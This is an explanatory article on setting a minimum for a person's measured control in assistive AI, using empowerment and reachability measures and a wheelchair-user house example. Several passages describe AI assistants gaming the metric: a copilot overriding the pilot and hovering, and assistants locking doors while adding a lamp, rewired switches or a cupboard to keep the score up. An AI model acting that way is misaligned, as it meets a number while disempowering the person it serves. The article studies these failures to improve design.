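# How to set a minimum level for a person's measured control or options in assistive AI

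## What a floor on a person's control consists of

An assistive AI is a program or robot that helps a particular person do things. Examples include coding assistants that complete a programmer's lines and powered wheelchairs that steer round obstacles. Such a system can be useful and still leave the person with less control over what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe a person who finds a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. The person arrives either way, but someone who walks can also stop halfway or turn back.

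Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this kind of control. A floor is a rule that the assistant, whatever else it does, may not reduce the person's measured control below a stated value, called the threshold.

A state describes the situation at one moment in as much detail as the model records, such as where the person is and which doors are open. An action is something the person or the assistant can do in a state, and each action leads, with some probability, to another state. The horizon is how many steps ahead one counts the person's possible actions and their results. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, call the horizon the central free parameter of their measure. Almost nobody controls much over one second, while over a year the person seems able to undo nearly every restriction short of injury.

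Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry into later states of the world. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach within the time horizon.

### Why a minimum and not a maximum

Most of the experiments maximize the person's measured control. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, a simulated robot earns reward for the empowerment of the people it moves among. Du and colleagues added the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to their assistant's reward.

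Du and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program shared the controls without knowing where the flags were. Computing empowerment in real time was too slow, so they used a stand-in, the variance of the craft's final positions across ten random continuations from each state. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed 33% of the time with the copilot trained on the control bonus and 17% with the one trained without it.

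That result came with a weight of 0.001, the best in a sweep from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Du and colleagues report that an assistant optimising mainly for empowerment could prevent landing altogether, which they attribute to too much emphasis on stability. This is unsurprising, since the score is higher for a steady craft in the air, which can still end up in many places, than for one on the ground.

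In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) say that perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that it can work against a person whose goal, once pursued, limits what else they can do. Many ordinary goals limit people in this way, such as boarding a train or going to bed.

A floor requires the assistant to keep the person's control at or above a threshold, but not to increase it further. Above the threshold, the assistant pursues another objective, such as the person's request, and gets no reward for extra control. The copilot then has no reason to hover, provided that the threshold is no higher than the control that remains after landing. If the threshold is higher than that, the floor rules out landing. A floor therefore solves the problem only with a suitable threshold, and which thresholds are suitable depends on how control is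 measured.

### A running example

Suppose a wheelchair user lives in a house with two storeys of eight rooms each. An AI assistant operates the doors, the lift and her powered chair on her spoken instructions. Time is divided into one-minute steps, and the horizon is ten steps. Within those ten minutes she can get to any of the 16 rooms, leave the front door locked or unlocked, and leave the lift upstairs or downstairs. That makes 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 distinguishable situations, each of which she can bring about for certain. Her empowerment is 6 bits, because 2 to the power of 6 is 64.

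The word "distinguishable" matters because extra options don't always add control. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates four doors, one too small for the person and two leading to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more control than opening two well-chosen ones. Similarly, a cupboard that the chair cannot enter adds nothing to the 64.

If the assistant locks the front door for the night and will not unlock it, 32 situations remain. If it instead stops the lift while she is upstairs, she keeps eight rooms and the front door, which makes 16. If it does both, she has 8. If it helps her into bed at her request, and getting back into the chair takes longer than ten minutes, she can control only the front door and the lift from bed, which leaves 4 situations even though nothing has gone wrong.

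### The four choices

In symbols a floor is the inequality

M(s) ≥ τ

where s is a state, M(s) is the person's measured control in that state, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold, in the same units as M. The threshold usually comes from some other quantity, the reference level R, by way of a rule f, so that τ = f(R). Somebody also has to settle in which states the inequality must hold and how anyone would know. Every floor therefore involves four choices.

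| Part | Symbol | What the designer decides | One setting for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | M | What to count, and over what horizon | Situations she can bring about within ten minutes |
| Reference level | R | Which quantity to start from | Her level in the chair today, 64 |
| Rule | f | How to get from R to τ | Take half, so τ = 32 |
| Test | the range of s | When to check, over which cases, from what data | Before each action of the assistant, in every state it could lead to, using a model of the house |

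With these settings, the night lock passes at exactly 32 and stopping the lift fails. Helping her to bed also fails, which is clearly the wrong result, and the fault could lie in more than one of the four parts.

**The measure.** Candidates include empowerment in bits, counts of reachable states, and attainable utility, which is how well the person could do at a given possible goal from the present state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) separates potential empowerment, the control someone could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, which is how much information their actual behaviour carries about what happens next. A wheelchair user who goes to the kitchen at eight every morning without fail has 6 bits of potential empowerment at that hour and almost no effective empowerment. A floor on effective empowerment would count her routine as a loss and miss a locked door that she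 never tries. Potential empowerment is therefore the better fit for protecting options, although much recent work on assistants uses effective empowerment because it is easier to estimate.

What a floor protects also depends on the model's level of detail. Salge and Polani point out that which of the person's capacities the robot will protect depends on which human senses are modeled. In the house example, the count of 64 ignores whether the lights are on, so an assistant could leave her in the dark without violating the floor.

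A more basic objection is that no single M is enough. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for evaluating assistants by whether they preserve the user's agency, argues for several measures over one score, since an assistant can finish a task while hiding trade-offs or pressing the user towards a choice. A designer can partly address this by imposing a separate inequality for each measure, but that still leaves out whatever nobody has measured. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of someone who receives a remote control to the universe but isn't told what the buttons do, and who is therefore not particularly empowered. A count of reachable states would put that person far above any threshold.

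Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to close this gap with a score for goal-attainment power, which combines a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals. Those chances come from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes and limited knowledge, so options that the person cannot use well add little to the score. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits, so the wheelchair user, who has 64 such goals, again scores 6 bits.

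**The reference level.** A person's control varies during the day, so a floor based on her current level depends on when it is measured. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, distinguishes an agent's current empowerment from its average over all possible states, weighted by their probability. If the wheelchair user can reach 4 situations during her eight hours in bed and 64 during her sixteen hours in the chair, her average is 44. A floor set at half her current level would be 2 if measured in bed and 32, sixteen times higher, if measured in the chair.

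The reference can also be hypothetical, such as the control the person would have if the assistant behaved differently. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reference. In its simulations of small grid worlds, an assistant learns to help one user while a bystander acts independently. The study compares the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with their empowerment under an assistant that acts at random. The bystander had less under the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained for. Those percentages depend on the choice of comparison as well as on the trained assistant. An assistant acting at random in a home would open and shut doors at all hours, so a guarantee to do no worse than that would protect the person living there very little.

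The simplest rule f sets the threshold τ equal to the reference level R, so no loss is acceptable. Other rules set τ to a fraction of R or to R minus a fixed margin. If the person names the threshold directly, neither R nor f is needed.

**The test.** A floor has to constrain the assistant before it acts, but Yang and colleagues computed the bystander's loss only after training, which is enough for a study. The test must also specify whether the inequality has to hold in every state or only on average. If the wheelchair user has all 64 situations available for 23 hours and spends one hour shut in a single room with no control over anything, her average for the day is still above 61.

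The bedtime problem shows how the parts interact. One fix is to change the test so that it exempts states she has asked for. The assistant then needs a reliable way to tell whether a request is her own or one it nudged her into making. Another fix is to change the measure by lengthening the horizon to an hour, which gives her time to get up and reach all 64 situations again. But the assistant could then lock her in a room for 50 minutes without violating the floor, because she could still reach all 64 in the last ten minutes.

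The test can use a complete model of the surroundings or a sample, like the ten random continuations in the lander study. Either way, as Salge and Polani note, the robot must be able to identify the human in its environment and have some model of what that human can perceive and do.

### Where the idea appears in the literature

Few authors have written directly about floors of this kind, and those who come close do so in passing. Salge and Polani wanted a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics that did not require a robot to understand words such as "harm". One of their proposals is that a robot should act by "maximizing, or at least preserving" human empowerment. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path, and the robot can stand in the beam to block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this and drops when the robot crowds the person, so the measure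 reflects both help and obstruction.

Salge and Polani name no threshold, but one would ease a difficulty they run into. One option, modeled on Asimov's ordering, is to put human empowerment strictly first and other aims after it. They reject this because some action will nearly always raise human empowerment slightly, so a robot under strict priority would never attend to anything else. They discuss weighted sums instead. A floor is another solution. It gives the person's control priority only up to τ, so small gains above τ no longer keep the robot from its other aims.

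Heitzig and Potham come closest to stating a floor. They say a robot could optimise something else while being required never to let their measure of long-term human power decrease, or never to let it fall below its starting value, though they warn that such a problem may have no solution. The two versions can set different minimums. Suppose the assistant gets a ramp installed that brings the garden within reach, raising the wheelchair user's count from 64 to 68. If her control may never decrease, 68 becomes the new minimum and removing the ramp breaks the rule, whereas a minimum set at the starting value stays at 64.

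They don't develop the remark further and turn to soft maximisation, in which better-scoring actions are more probable but the top one is not certain to be chosen. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) had already used this method, partly because any such metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation might then drive those aspects to bad values. This is also a reason to use a floor, since the AI then has no incentive to raise the metric further once the person is above the threshold.

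Their constraint would also apply to an aggregate over everybody, which is weaker than a floor for each person. A parameter ξ sets how strongly the aggregate resists inequality. Suppose ξ = 2 and each person has 1 bit of power, meaning two certain options. If one person falls to zero bits, no gain to three others can make up for it at that moment, but large enough gains to four others can. A floor on the aggregate could therefore hold while one member of the group lost their last choice.

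*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses a related idea, non-obstruction, alongside several definitions of an AI that people can shut down. Under non-obstruction, switching the AI on must not leave the person worse off for any goal in a stated set. In the terms used above, the measure is attainable utility, the reference level is what the person could achieve with the AI off, the rule is τ = R, and the test covers each goal separately.

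### Built systems

Searches up to December 2026 found no built system that enforces a floor on a person's measured control, though one may exist. Several systems have some of the parts.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a coding assistant that uses a threshold. They cut human-written programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the text after each cut was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation that stayed predictable enough, and so to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Participants in an 18-person study preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. But the threshold applies to the predictability of the suggested text, which determines when the assistant stops writing. The method doesn't check that the programmer's control stays above any level.

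Yang and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. A sum doesn't set a minimum for the bystander, because a large enough gain for the user can offset any loss to the bystander.

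In shared control, where a person and a machine steer the same device, existing hard limits protect safety rather than the person's control. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller with 66 participants in a simulated environment. The controller must always satisfy its safety constraints, and within them it departs as little as possible from what the user intends. A floor would make a minimum level of the person's control one of the constraints. It would then need recursive feasibility, which this controller already has, meaning that no action taken now may leave the controller without a permitted action later. In the house, an assistant that let the lift's backup battery run down might satisfy M(s) ≥ 32 all afternoon but have no way of satisfying it once the power failed.

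## What a threshold in bits allows and forbids

When every action has a certain result, a threshold in bits corresponds to a number of situations, so a floor of 5 bits keeps at least 32 of the wheelchair user's 64 situations available. But commands sometimes misfire, and a chair can stop anywhere along a corridor. The number of bits then depends on several assumptions, and a designer who doesn't know them can't tell what the threshold protects.

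### How actions become bits

The calculation treats the person's surroundings as a communication channel. She puts in an action, or a sequence of actions lasting the whole horizon, and a later state of the world comes out. An observer who doesn't know what she will do is uncertain about that state. Learning her action removes some of the uncertainty, and the average amount it removes is the mutual information between action and state:

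I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action and S is the later state. H(S), the entropy of S, is the observer's uncertainty about the state before learning the action. For n equally likely states, it is log₂ n bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. If the person's actions make no difference to the state, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

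Mutual information also depends on how often she takes each action, and someone who always does the same thing scores zero. Empowerment is the highest value that any pattern of behaviour could give:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. As *Empowerment* points out, the p(a) that reaches the maximum need not resemble how anyone behaves, so the wheelchair user's fixed morning routine costs her nothing.

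If results are uncertain, there is usually no simple formula for the maximum. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds it by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every action the same probability, and work out how likely each outcome then is overall.
2. Score each action. For each of its outcomes, take log₂ of how many times likelier the outcome is under this action than overall, and average over the action's outcomes.
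3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities until the average score, weighted by them, stops rising noticeably. That average is the empowerment.

Suppose the assistant accepts three commands for the front door, "lock", "bolt" and "open", and the first two both lock it. If each command has probability 1/3, the door ends up locked two times in three. "Open" scores 1.58 and the other two score 0.58, for an average of 0.92 bits. The adjustment raises the probability of "open" to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4. Both outcomes are now equally likely, every command scores exactly 1, and the algorithm stops at 1 bit. This is correct because the door can only end up locked or open, and a second command for locking it doesn't add another outcome.

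Each intermediate average is achieved by some p(a), so it cannot exceed the true maximum. Stopping early therefore understates the person's control, which is the safer mistake when checking a minimum. The number of possible action sequences is a bigger difficulty. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly ten million sequences over ten steps. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the algorithm cannot solve large problems exactly, so anyone working outside a toy world has to estimate the person's control.

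If every action has one certain outcome, the algorithm is unnecessary. Knowing the action then determines the state, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the largest H(S) the person can produce. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and some p(a) always makes them so. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. *Empowerment* gives the example of a ten-by-ten maze, where the values for five steps range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. This means a person can reach 11 cells from the most confined cell and 46 from the best-placed one. Under a floor of 4 bits, an assistant would not be allowed to leave a person anywhere with fewer than 16 cells in reach.

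### Half of what?

A designer who wants the wheelchair user to keep "half her control" could mean half of her 6 bits, which leaves 3 bits (8 situations), or half of her 64 situations, which leaves 32 situations (5 bits). The table applies both rules, and one in between, to the assistant's actions in the house.

| Rule | Threshold in bits | Threshold in situations | Lock the front door (32 left) | Stop the lift (16 left) | Do both (8 left) |
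|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half the bits | 3 | 8 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lose at most 2 bits | 4 | 16 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep half the situations | 5 | 32 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Keeping half the bits leaves the square root of the original number of situations. Someone who starts with 16 situations keeps 4, or 25%, while someone who starts with 1,024 keeps 32, or about 3%. The rule therefore permits larger proportional losses for people who start with more control. A fixed limit on bits lost permits the same proportional loss wherever a person starts, because each lost bit halves the number of situations. A limit of 1 bit, for example, means keeping at least half of them.

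Averages also depend on the unit. The wheelchair user's average over the day, including her hours in bed, was 44 situations. Averaged in bits, the same day comes to 4.67, which corresponds to about 25 situations. A designer who uses the daily average as the reference level gets a figure nearly twice as high by averaging situations as by averaging bits, so a percentage of someone's control is ambiguous unless its unit is stated.

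### The horizon and the record of the outcome

Empowerment generally rises as the horizon lengthens, because more steps give more places to end up. In the maze, a person can move in four directions or stay put, so one step leads to at most 5 outcomes, or 2.32 bits. At that horizon, someone shut in a small room can score as high as someone in an open field. *Empowerment* observes that at a hundred steps every cell can be reached from every other, so the score is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Every position would then meet a floor of 6 bits, and none would meet a floor of 7. A floor can separate good positions from bad ones only at horizons between these extremes.

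The horizon can also change which positions score best. *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. The later state is drawn from a random future moment, which is further ahead on average when the factor is higher. In one of its grid worlds, a wall with a doorway divides a room in two. With a factor of 0.5, the later state is one step ahead on average, and the best positions are the middles of the two halves. With a factor of 0.95, it is 19 steps ahead on average, and the best position is the doorway. An assistant that moves someone from the middle of one half to the doorway would therefore seem to hinder them at 0.5 and help them at 0.95.

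The designer must also decide what S records. If a person can flip a light switch or leave it alone once a minute, the light is either on or off after ten minutes, so an S that records only the final state gives 1 bit. If S records the whole history of the light, there are 2 to the power of 10 possible histories, which gives 10 bits. Researchers use both conventions, and neither is wrong, but a threshold carried over from one to the other would be meaningless. If S also recorded every past action, the five-step maze would score 11.6 bits in every cell, since there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, and the walls would no longer affect the result.

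### Misfires

Suppose the assistant mishears 11% of the wheelchair user's commands to lock or unlock the front door and does the opposite, and that she has time for only one command. A reliable two-way choice carries 1 bit. This one carries

1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.50 bits.

The door still responds correctly eight times out of nine, but its 11% misfire rate removes half a bit of her control. Small failure rates have a large effect on this scale. A 5% misfire rate removes 0.29 bits, and a 1% rate removes 0.08. If everything else in the house works, the faulty door leaves her with 5.5 bits, which meets a minimum of 5 but not one of 5.6.

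A capacity of half a bit per command is hard to interpret. It corresponds to 2^0.5, or about 1.41, options, and a person can't have a fractional number of options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that capacity describes what is achievable over many repeated uses. Over a long series of commands, with enough clever repetition, a person could communicate roughly one reliable yes-or-no choice for every two commands. That average is useful for designing a modem, but of little use to someone who needs a single command to lock the door tonight.

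Heavy noise leaves very few bits even when there are many actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues randomly generated 50,000 states, each with eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if the actions could have produced each outcome with certainty. A threshold calculated from a deterministic model of a home could therefore be far higher than a person can reach in the real one.

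If "lock" always opens a door and "open" always locks it, the door still has a capacity of one full bit, because the outcome depends entirely on what she says. Capacity measures how well her commands and the outcomes can be told apart, so swapping the labels doesn't change it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an earlier, similar observation that randomly shuffling the key bindings of an assistive interface leaves the information from a user's commands to the next state unchanged. A person could learn to use one reversed door. But an assistant that rewired every switch in the house would meet a 6-bit minimum that same day, even though she could hardly get anything done.

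### Continuous worlds

A chair can stop at infinitely many points along a corridor, so counting outcomes gives no finite answer. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, handle this by assuming that the sensor reading the result is slightly noisy, which keeps the capacity finite. They also approximate the world as linear near its present course and limit how much effort the agent can spend. For a single quantity, such as the chair's position, their formula reduces to

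E ≈ ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

The signal variance measures how widely the person can spread the chair's position by her own actions, and the noise variance measures how imprecisely the sensor reads that position. If she can produce a spread (standard deviation) of 1 metre and the noise is 10 centimetres, she has 3.3 bits. She has 6.6 bits with 1 centimetre of noise and 10.0 with 1 millimetre. Each tenfold improvement in the assumed sensor adds 3.3 bits, though nothing about her or her chair has changed. She would therefore fall short of a 6-bit minimum if the noise is assumed to be 10 centimetres, but easily exceed it if the noise is assumed to be 1 millimetre.

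A sensible noise level is the smallest difference that matters to the person, which may be a few centimetres for getting through a doorway. The designer should state the noise level alongside the threshold, the effort limit, the horizon and the base of the logarithm. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A threshold of 4 nats copied as 4 bits would be about 30% too low.

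In their work with several agents, each agent treats the others' actions as extra noise in its own channel, so a neighbour whose actions it can't predict reduces its capacity. Similarly, an assistant that moves furniture about in ways a person can't predict lowers her capacity in bits, even if it never blocks her way.

If the noise is set too small, a person can have a high score even when her options barely differ. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in a continuous world a state can have unlimited empowerment while all the available behaviours end arbitrarily close together. If the person's rewards vary smoothly with position, those behaviours are all worth almost the same to her. For example, someone strapped into a chair who can move one finger only by hair's breadths could score any number of bits.

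### Nine bits of nothing

Even in a small world without noise, a person can have more bits of measured control and be less able to get anything she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with a person in a hub, four rooms leading off it and a board of seven switches. She has three steps, and once she enters a room she stays there. Her possible goals are the four rooms, not the switches. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and disable the switches.

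With the switches working, she can flip any one of the seven or do nothing, so she has 8 choices at each step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. With the rooms open, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories.

| Robot's choice | Possible histories | Bits | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
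| Switches work, rooms blocked | 512 | 9 | None |
| Rooms open, switches dead | 13 | 3.70 | All four |

The useless board meets a floor of 4 bits, while the interface that lets her do everything she might want falls below it. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because the board also passes any threshold that the open rooms pass. Adding switches or steps widens the gap in bits without limit.

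The result still holds if S is only the final state, not the full history. The board then scores 6 bits for its 64 reachable settings, and the rooms score 2.32 bits for their 5 final locations. The wheelchair user also has 6 bits when she can move freely around her house. An assistant could exploit this without any special board. A lamp with 256 brightness levels provides 8 bits by itself if the model records them all, so the assistant could install one by her bed, lock every door and still satisfy a floor of 6 bits.

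One remedy is to restrict S to things that matter. Ji and colleagues did this in simulations where an agent maximises its own empowerment. In an arena with a ball, a four-legged agent learned to walk to the middle when they computed empowerment over all 42 variables, including every joint angle, but learned to go to the ball when they computed it over the ball's position alone. In a survival game, they counted only the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because full control over those would include being able to make oneself ill.

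The remedy works for the switchboard. If S records only her location, the board scores zero and the open rooms score 2.32 bits, so a floor of 2 bits correctly rejects the board and accepts the rooms. But someone now has to decide which variables matter to the person. Empowerment was attractive mainly because it needed no such judgement, and the paper *Empowerment* lists independence from any particular task among the measure's aims.

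When no such judgement is available, a floor in bits still protects someone whose goals are equally likely to concern any state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* considers a world with finitely many states and gives each one a random reward, favouring none of them. If the person then picks the best of her available behaviours, her average reward is at least about half the mutual information between behaviour and later state, with information measured in nats and rewards suitably scaled. This guarantee doesn't cover the switchboard, because all the goals there concern the rooms. Most people's goals similarly favour some states over others, and the paper also proves that with such rewards a state can have very high empowerment and be worth almost nothing.

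The guarantee is also only a lower limit, so a state with more bits isn't necessarily better. In one of the paper's examples, a state from which the agent can reliably reach two outcomes has more bits than a state from which it can reach three outcomes less reliably, but the second state gives higher rewards on average.

### A cut-off in use

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold in bits to train their coding assistant to supply only predictable text. The information in a continuation is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives it, so text with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit and text with a probability of 1/16 carries 4. In each training example, the text that the assistant learns to supply carries less than η (eta) bits in total, so its probability is above 2^−η.

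The information in a suggestion adds up with each token (a word or part of one), so the threshold η limits how long the suggestion can be. In very routine code, the model might give each token a probability of 93%, which means each carries about 0.1 bits. A threshold of 0.32 bits then allows three tokens, and a threshold of 4 bits allows about 39. Where the programmer faces a real decision, a single token may carry several bits and end the suggestion immediately.

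In simulations, with a language model playing the programmer, they set η to 0.32, without explaining why. At that setting, the model had to give the whole suggestion a probability of at least 80%. For the study with people, they set η to 4 because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. That admits suggestions with a probability as low as 6%. The change from 80% to 6% in the same method suggests that a good cut-off in one setting is a poor guide for another.

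In the simulations, one trained assistant, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, helped the simulated programmer solve 17.6% of 554 problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. When a different language model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. In that second test, the programmer accepted only 32% of the assistant's suggestions but 54% of those from an untrained version limited to ten tokens, whose shorter suggestions were easier to accept but solved fewer problems.

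In the study with people, the comparison was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Trained with η = 4 | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

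The trained assistant offered about a third as much text in total, and participants kept more of what they accepted. They also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with 18 people that difference could easily be due to chance. The full study tested only one value of η, so the evidence for choosing 4 over 3 or 6 comes only from the pilot.

Setting a floor of 4 bits on the programmer's control would require a lower limit on their effective empowerment. The information in the next piece of text gives an estimated upper limit instead. When that upper limit is low, little is at stake, so the assistant can fill in the text. The cut-off also applies to each suggestion separately. A typical participant accepted about 17 suggestions, which at up to 4 bits each could together have settled nearly 70 bits of the program without any one of them exceeding the cut-off.

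## What a threshold in reachable states allows and forbids

A designer can set the threshold as a number of reachable states, without using information theory. The threshold can also be based on which states a person can reach and how soon.

### Three floors

The usual definition comes from research on side effects, the unintended changes a machine makes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

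R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state), N is the number of steps needed to reach y, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. With γ = 0.9 and one-minute steps, a state one minute away scores 0.9 and a state ten minutes away scores 0.35. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy, so a room the wheelchair user can enter next month counts as much as one she can enter now.

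The threshold must count the states that the person can reach under their own policies. Krakovna and colleagues measured what the machine itself could still reach, and Naiff and Goel note in their review, *Low-impact agency* (2023), that such measures usually do this. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

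Three different floors follow from the definition.

| Floor on | Condition in state s | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The number of reachable states | At least τ states have R(s; y) ≥ c | Delays, and swaps of one state for another |
| Average reachability | The mean of R(s; y) over all states is at least τ | Losses made up for by faster access elsewhere |
| A named list | R(s; y) ≥ τ for every y on the list | Any loss that is not on the list |

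Counting reachable states requires a cut-off c. Without one, a door that opens one time in a thousand would count as open. In the house, where every action works as intended, setting γ = 0.9 and c = 0.9^10 reproduces the ten-minute horizon and the count of 64.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 63 situations other than her present one is four minutes away. Her average reachability is then 0.66. If the assistant slows the doors and the lift so that each takes eight minutes to reach, the average drops to 0.44, but the count stays at 64. However, the average can rise even when she loses options. If the assistant permanently closes off 16 situations and brings the rest within one minute, her average rises to 0.68.

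### Small losses and large ones

A simpler rule would require only that the person can get back to a baseline state, such as the one she started in. Which baseline to use is a separate choice. Krakovna and colleagues call the corresponding measure unreachability. It equals 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the present state and s′ is the baseline.

One test used the Box environment, a small grid in which a box stands between an agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can later push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Since the agent can't restore the exact starting state on either route, unreachability is 1, its maximum, for both, even though pushing the box right is nearly harmless and pushing it into the corner is permanent.

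Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Pushing the box into the corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, so it scores much worse than pushing it to the right. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each measure as a penalty, trying eight penalty weights and averaging over 20 runs. On a scale where the safe route scores 1 and the corner scores 0, agents penalised for unreachability scored 0 with every baseline tested. Those penalised for relative reachability came close to 1.

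A home can almost never be returned to its exact starting state, because ordinary acts such as drinking the milk change it for good. A floor on the ability to return to that state would soon fail, and after that it could not distinguish between the assistant's later actions. Relative reachability still can. If a situation scores 1 when the wheelchair user can bring it about within ten minutes and 0 otherwise, locking the front door causes a loss of 32/64, or 0.5, and stopping the lift causes a loss of 0.75. The floor then becomes a cap on this loss.

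Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a hard constraint. Their example is an agent asked to make an omelette, which could never break an egg if it had to keep its starting state reachable. A cap above zero on the loss of reachable states avoids this problem by allowing some irreversible change. The cap also limits the loss however valuable the task is, which matters for a floor, whereas under a penalty a sufficiently valuable task can justify any loss.

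The exact measure requires calculating reachability for every pair of states, which is 4,096 pairs in the house. Adding twenty lamps and blinds with two settings each would raise this to about 67 million states and 4.5 quadrillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is impractical beyond small grids and suggest using a set of representative states.

### How finely to describe a room

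The model of the house treats the kitchen as one place. If a more careful engineer divides it into a hundred positions and leaves the other 15 rooms alone, the model has 115 places. With the front door and the lift included, the number of reachable states rises from 64 to 460, although the wheelchair user has gained nothing.

More seriously, the inflated count lets the assistant confine her without breaching the floor. If the assistant shuts her in the kitchen, she keeps 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 situations, or 87% of the total, which satisfies a rule that she must keep half. Under the old description she would have kept 4 of 64, which breaks the rule. Relative reachability has the same fault because it averages over the same list of states. Its figure for shutting her in the kitchen falls from 0.94 under the old description to 0.13 under the new one.

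As with sensor noise, the designer has to decide which differences matter to people, because no neutral description of the world settles this. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about a machine that measures its impact by the movement of large objects. If its actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years, the measured impact of killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

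### The front door for a cupboard

Suppose the assistant stops unlocking the front door, so the wheelchair user can't leave the house, but fits a motor to a cupboard door that she can now open and close by voice. Her 16 rooms, two cupboard settings and two lift positions again combine to give 64 reachable states. That total meets a floor on the count even at its strictest setting.

Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalising lost empowerment. An agent might put a vase on a conveyor belt in place of a dish of sushi, and its empowerment could stay the same, so the penalty would not deter it from destroying the vase. Relative reachability counts the loss in such a swap, because gains don't cancel losses. With the cupboard included, the house has 128 possible situations. She could reach 64 of them before the change and has lost 32 of those, so the loss is 32/128, or 0.25, whether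 or not she gets the cupboard.

One remaining problem is that the score depends on what the model includes. The same lock scored 0.5 before anyone added the cupboard, so a cap of 0.3 would have forbidden it then and would permit it now. Another problem is that the measure treats the two doors alike. If she had been able to work both from the start, she could have reached all 128 situations, and losing the use of either door would have scored 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value access to some states far more than others.

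### Why count options at all?

Economists had examined the same question decades earlier, under the name of freedom of choice. They compared opportunity sets, meaning the sets of options from which a person may choose one. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms leave plain counting as the only possible ranking:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
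2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

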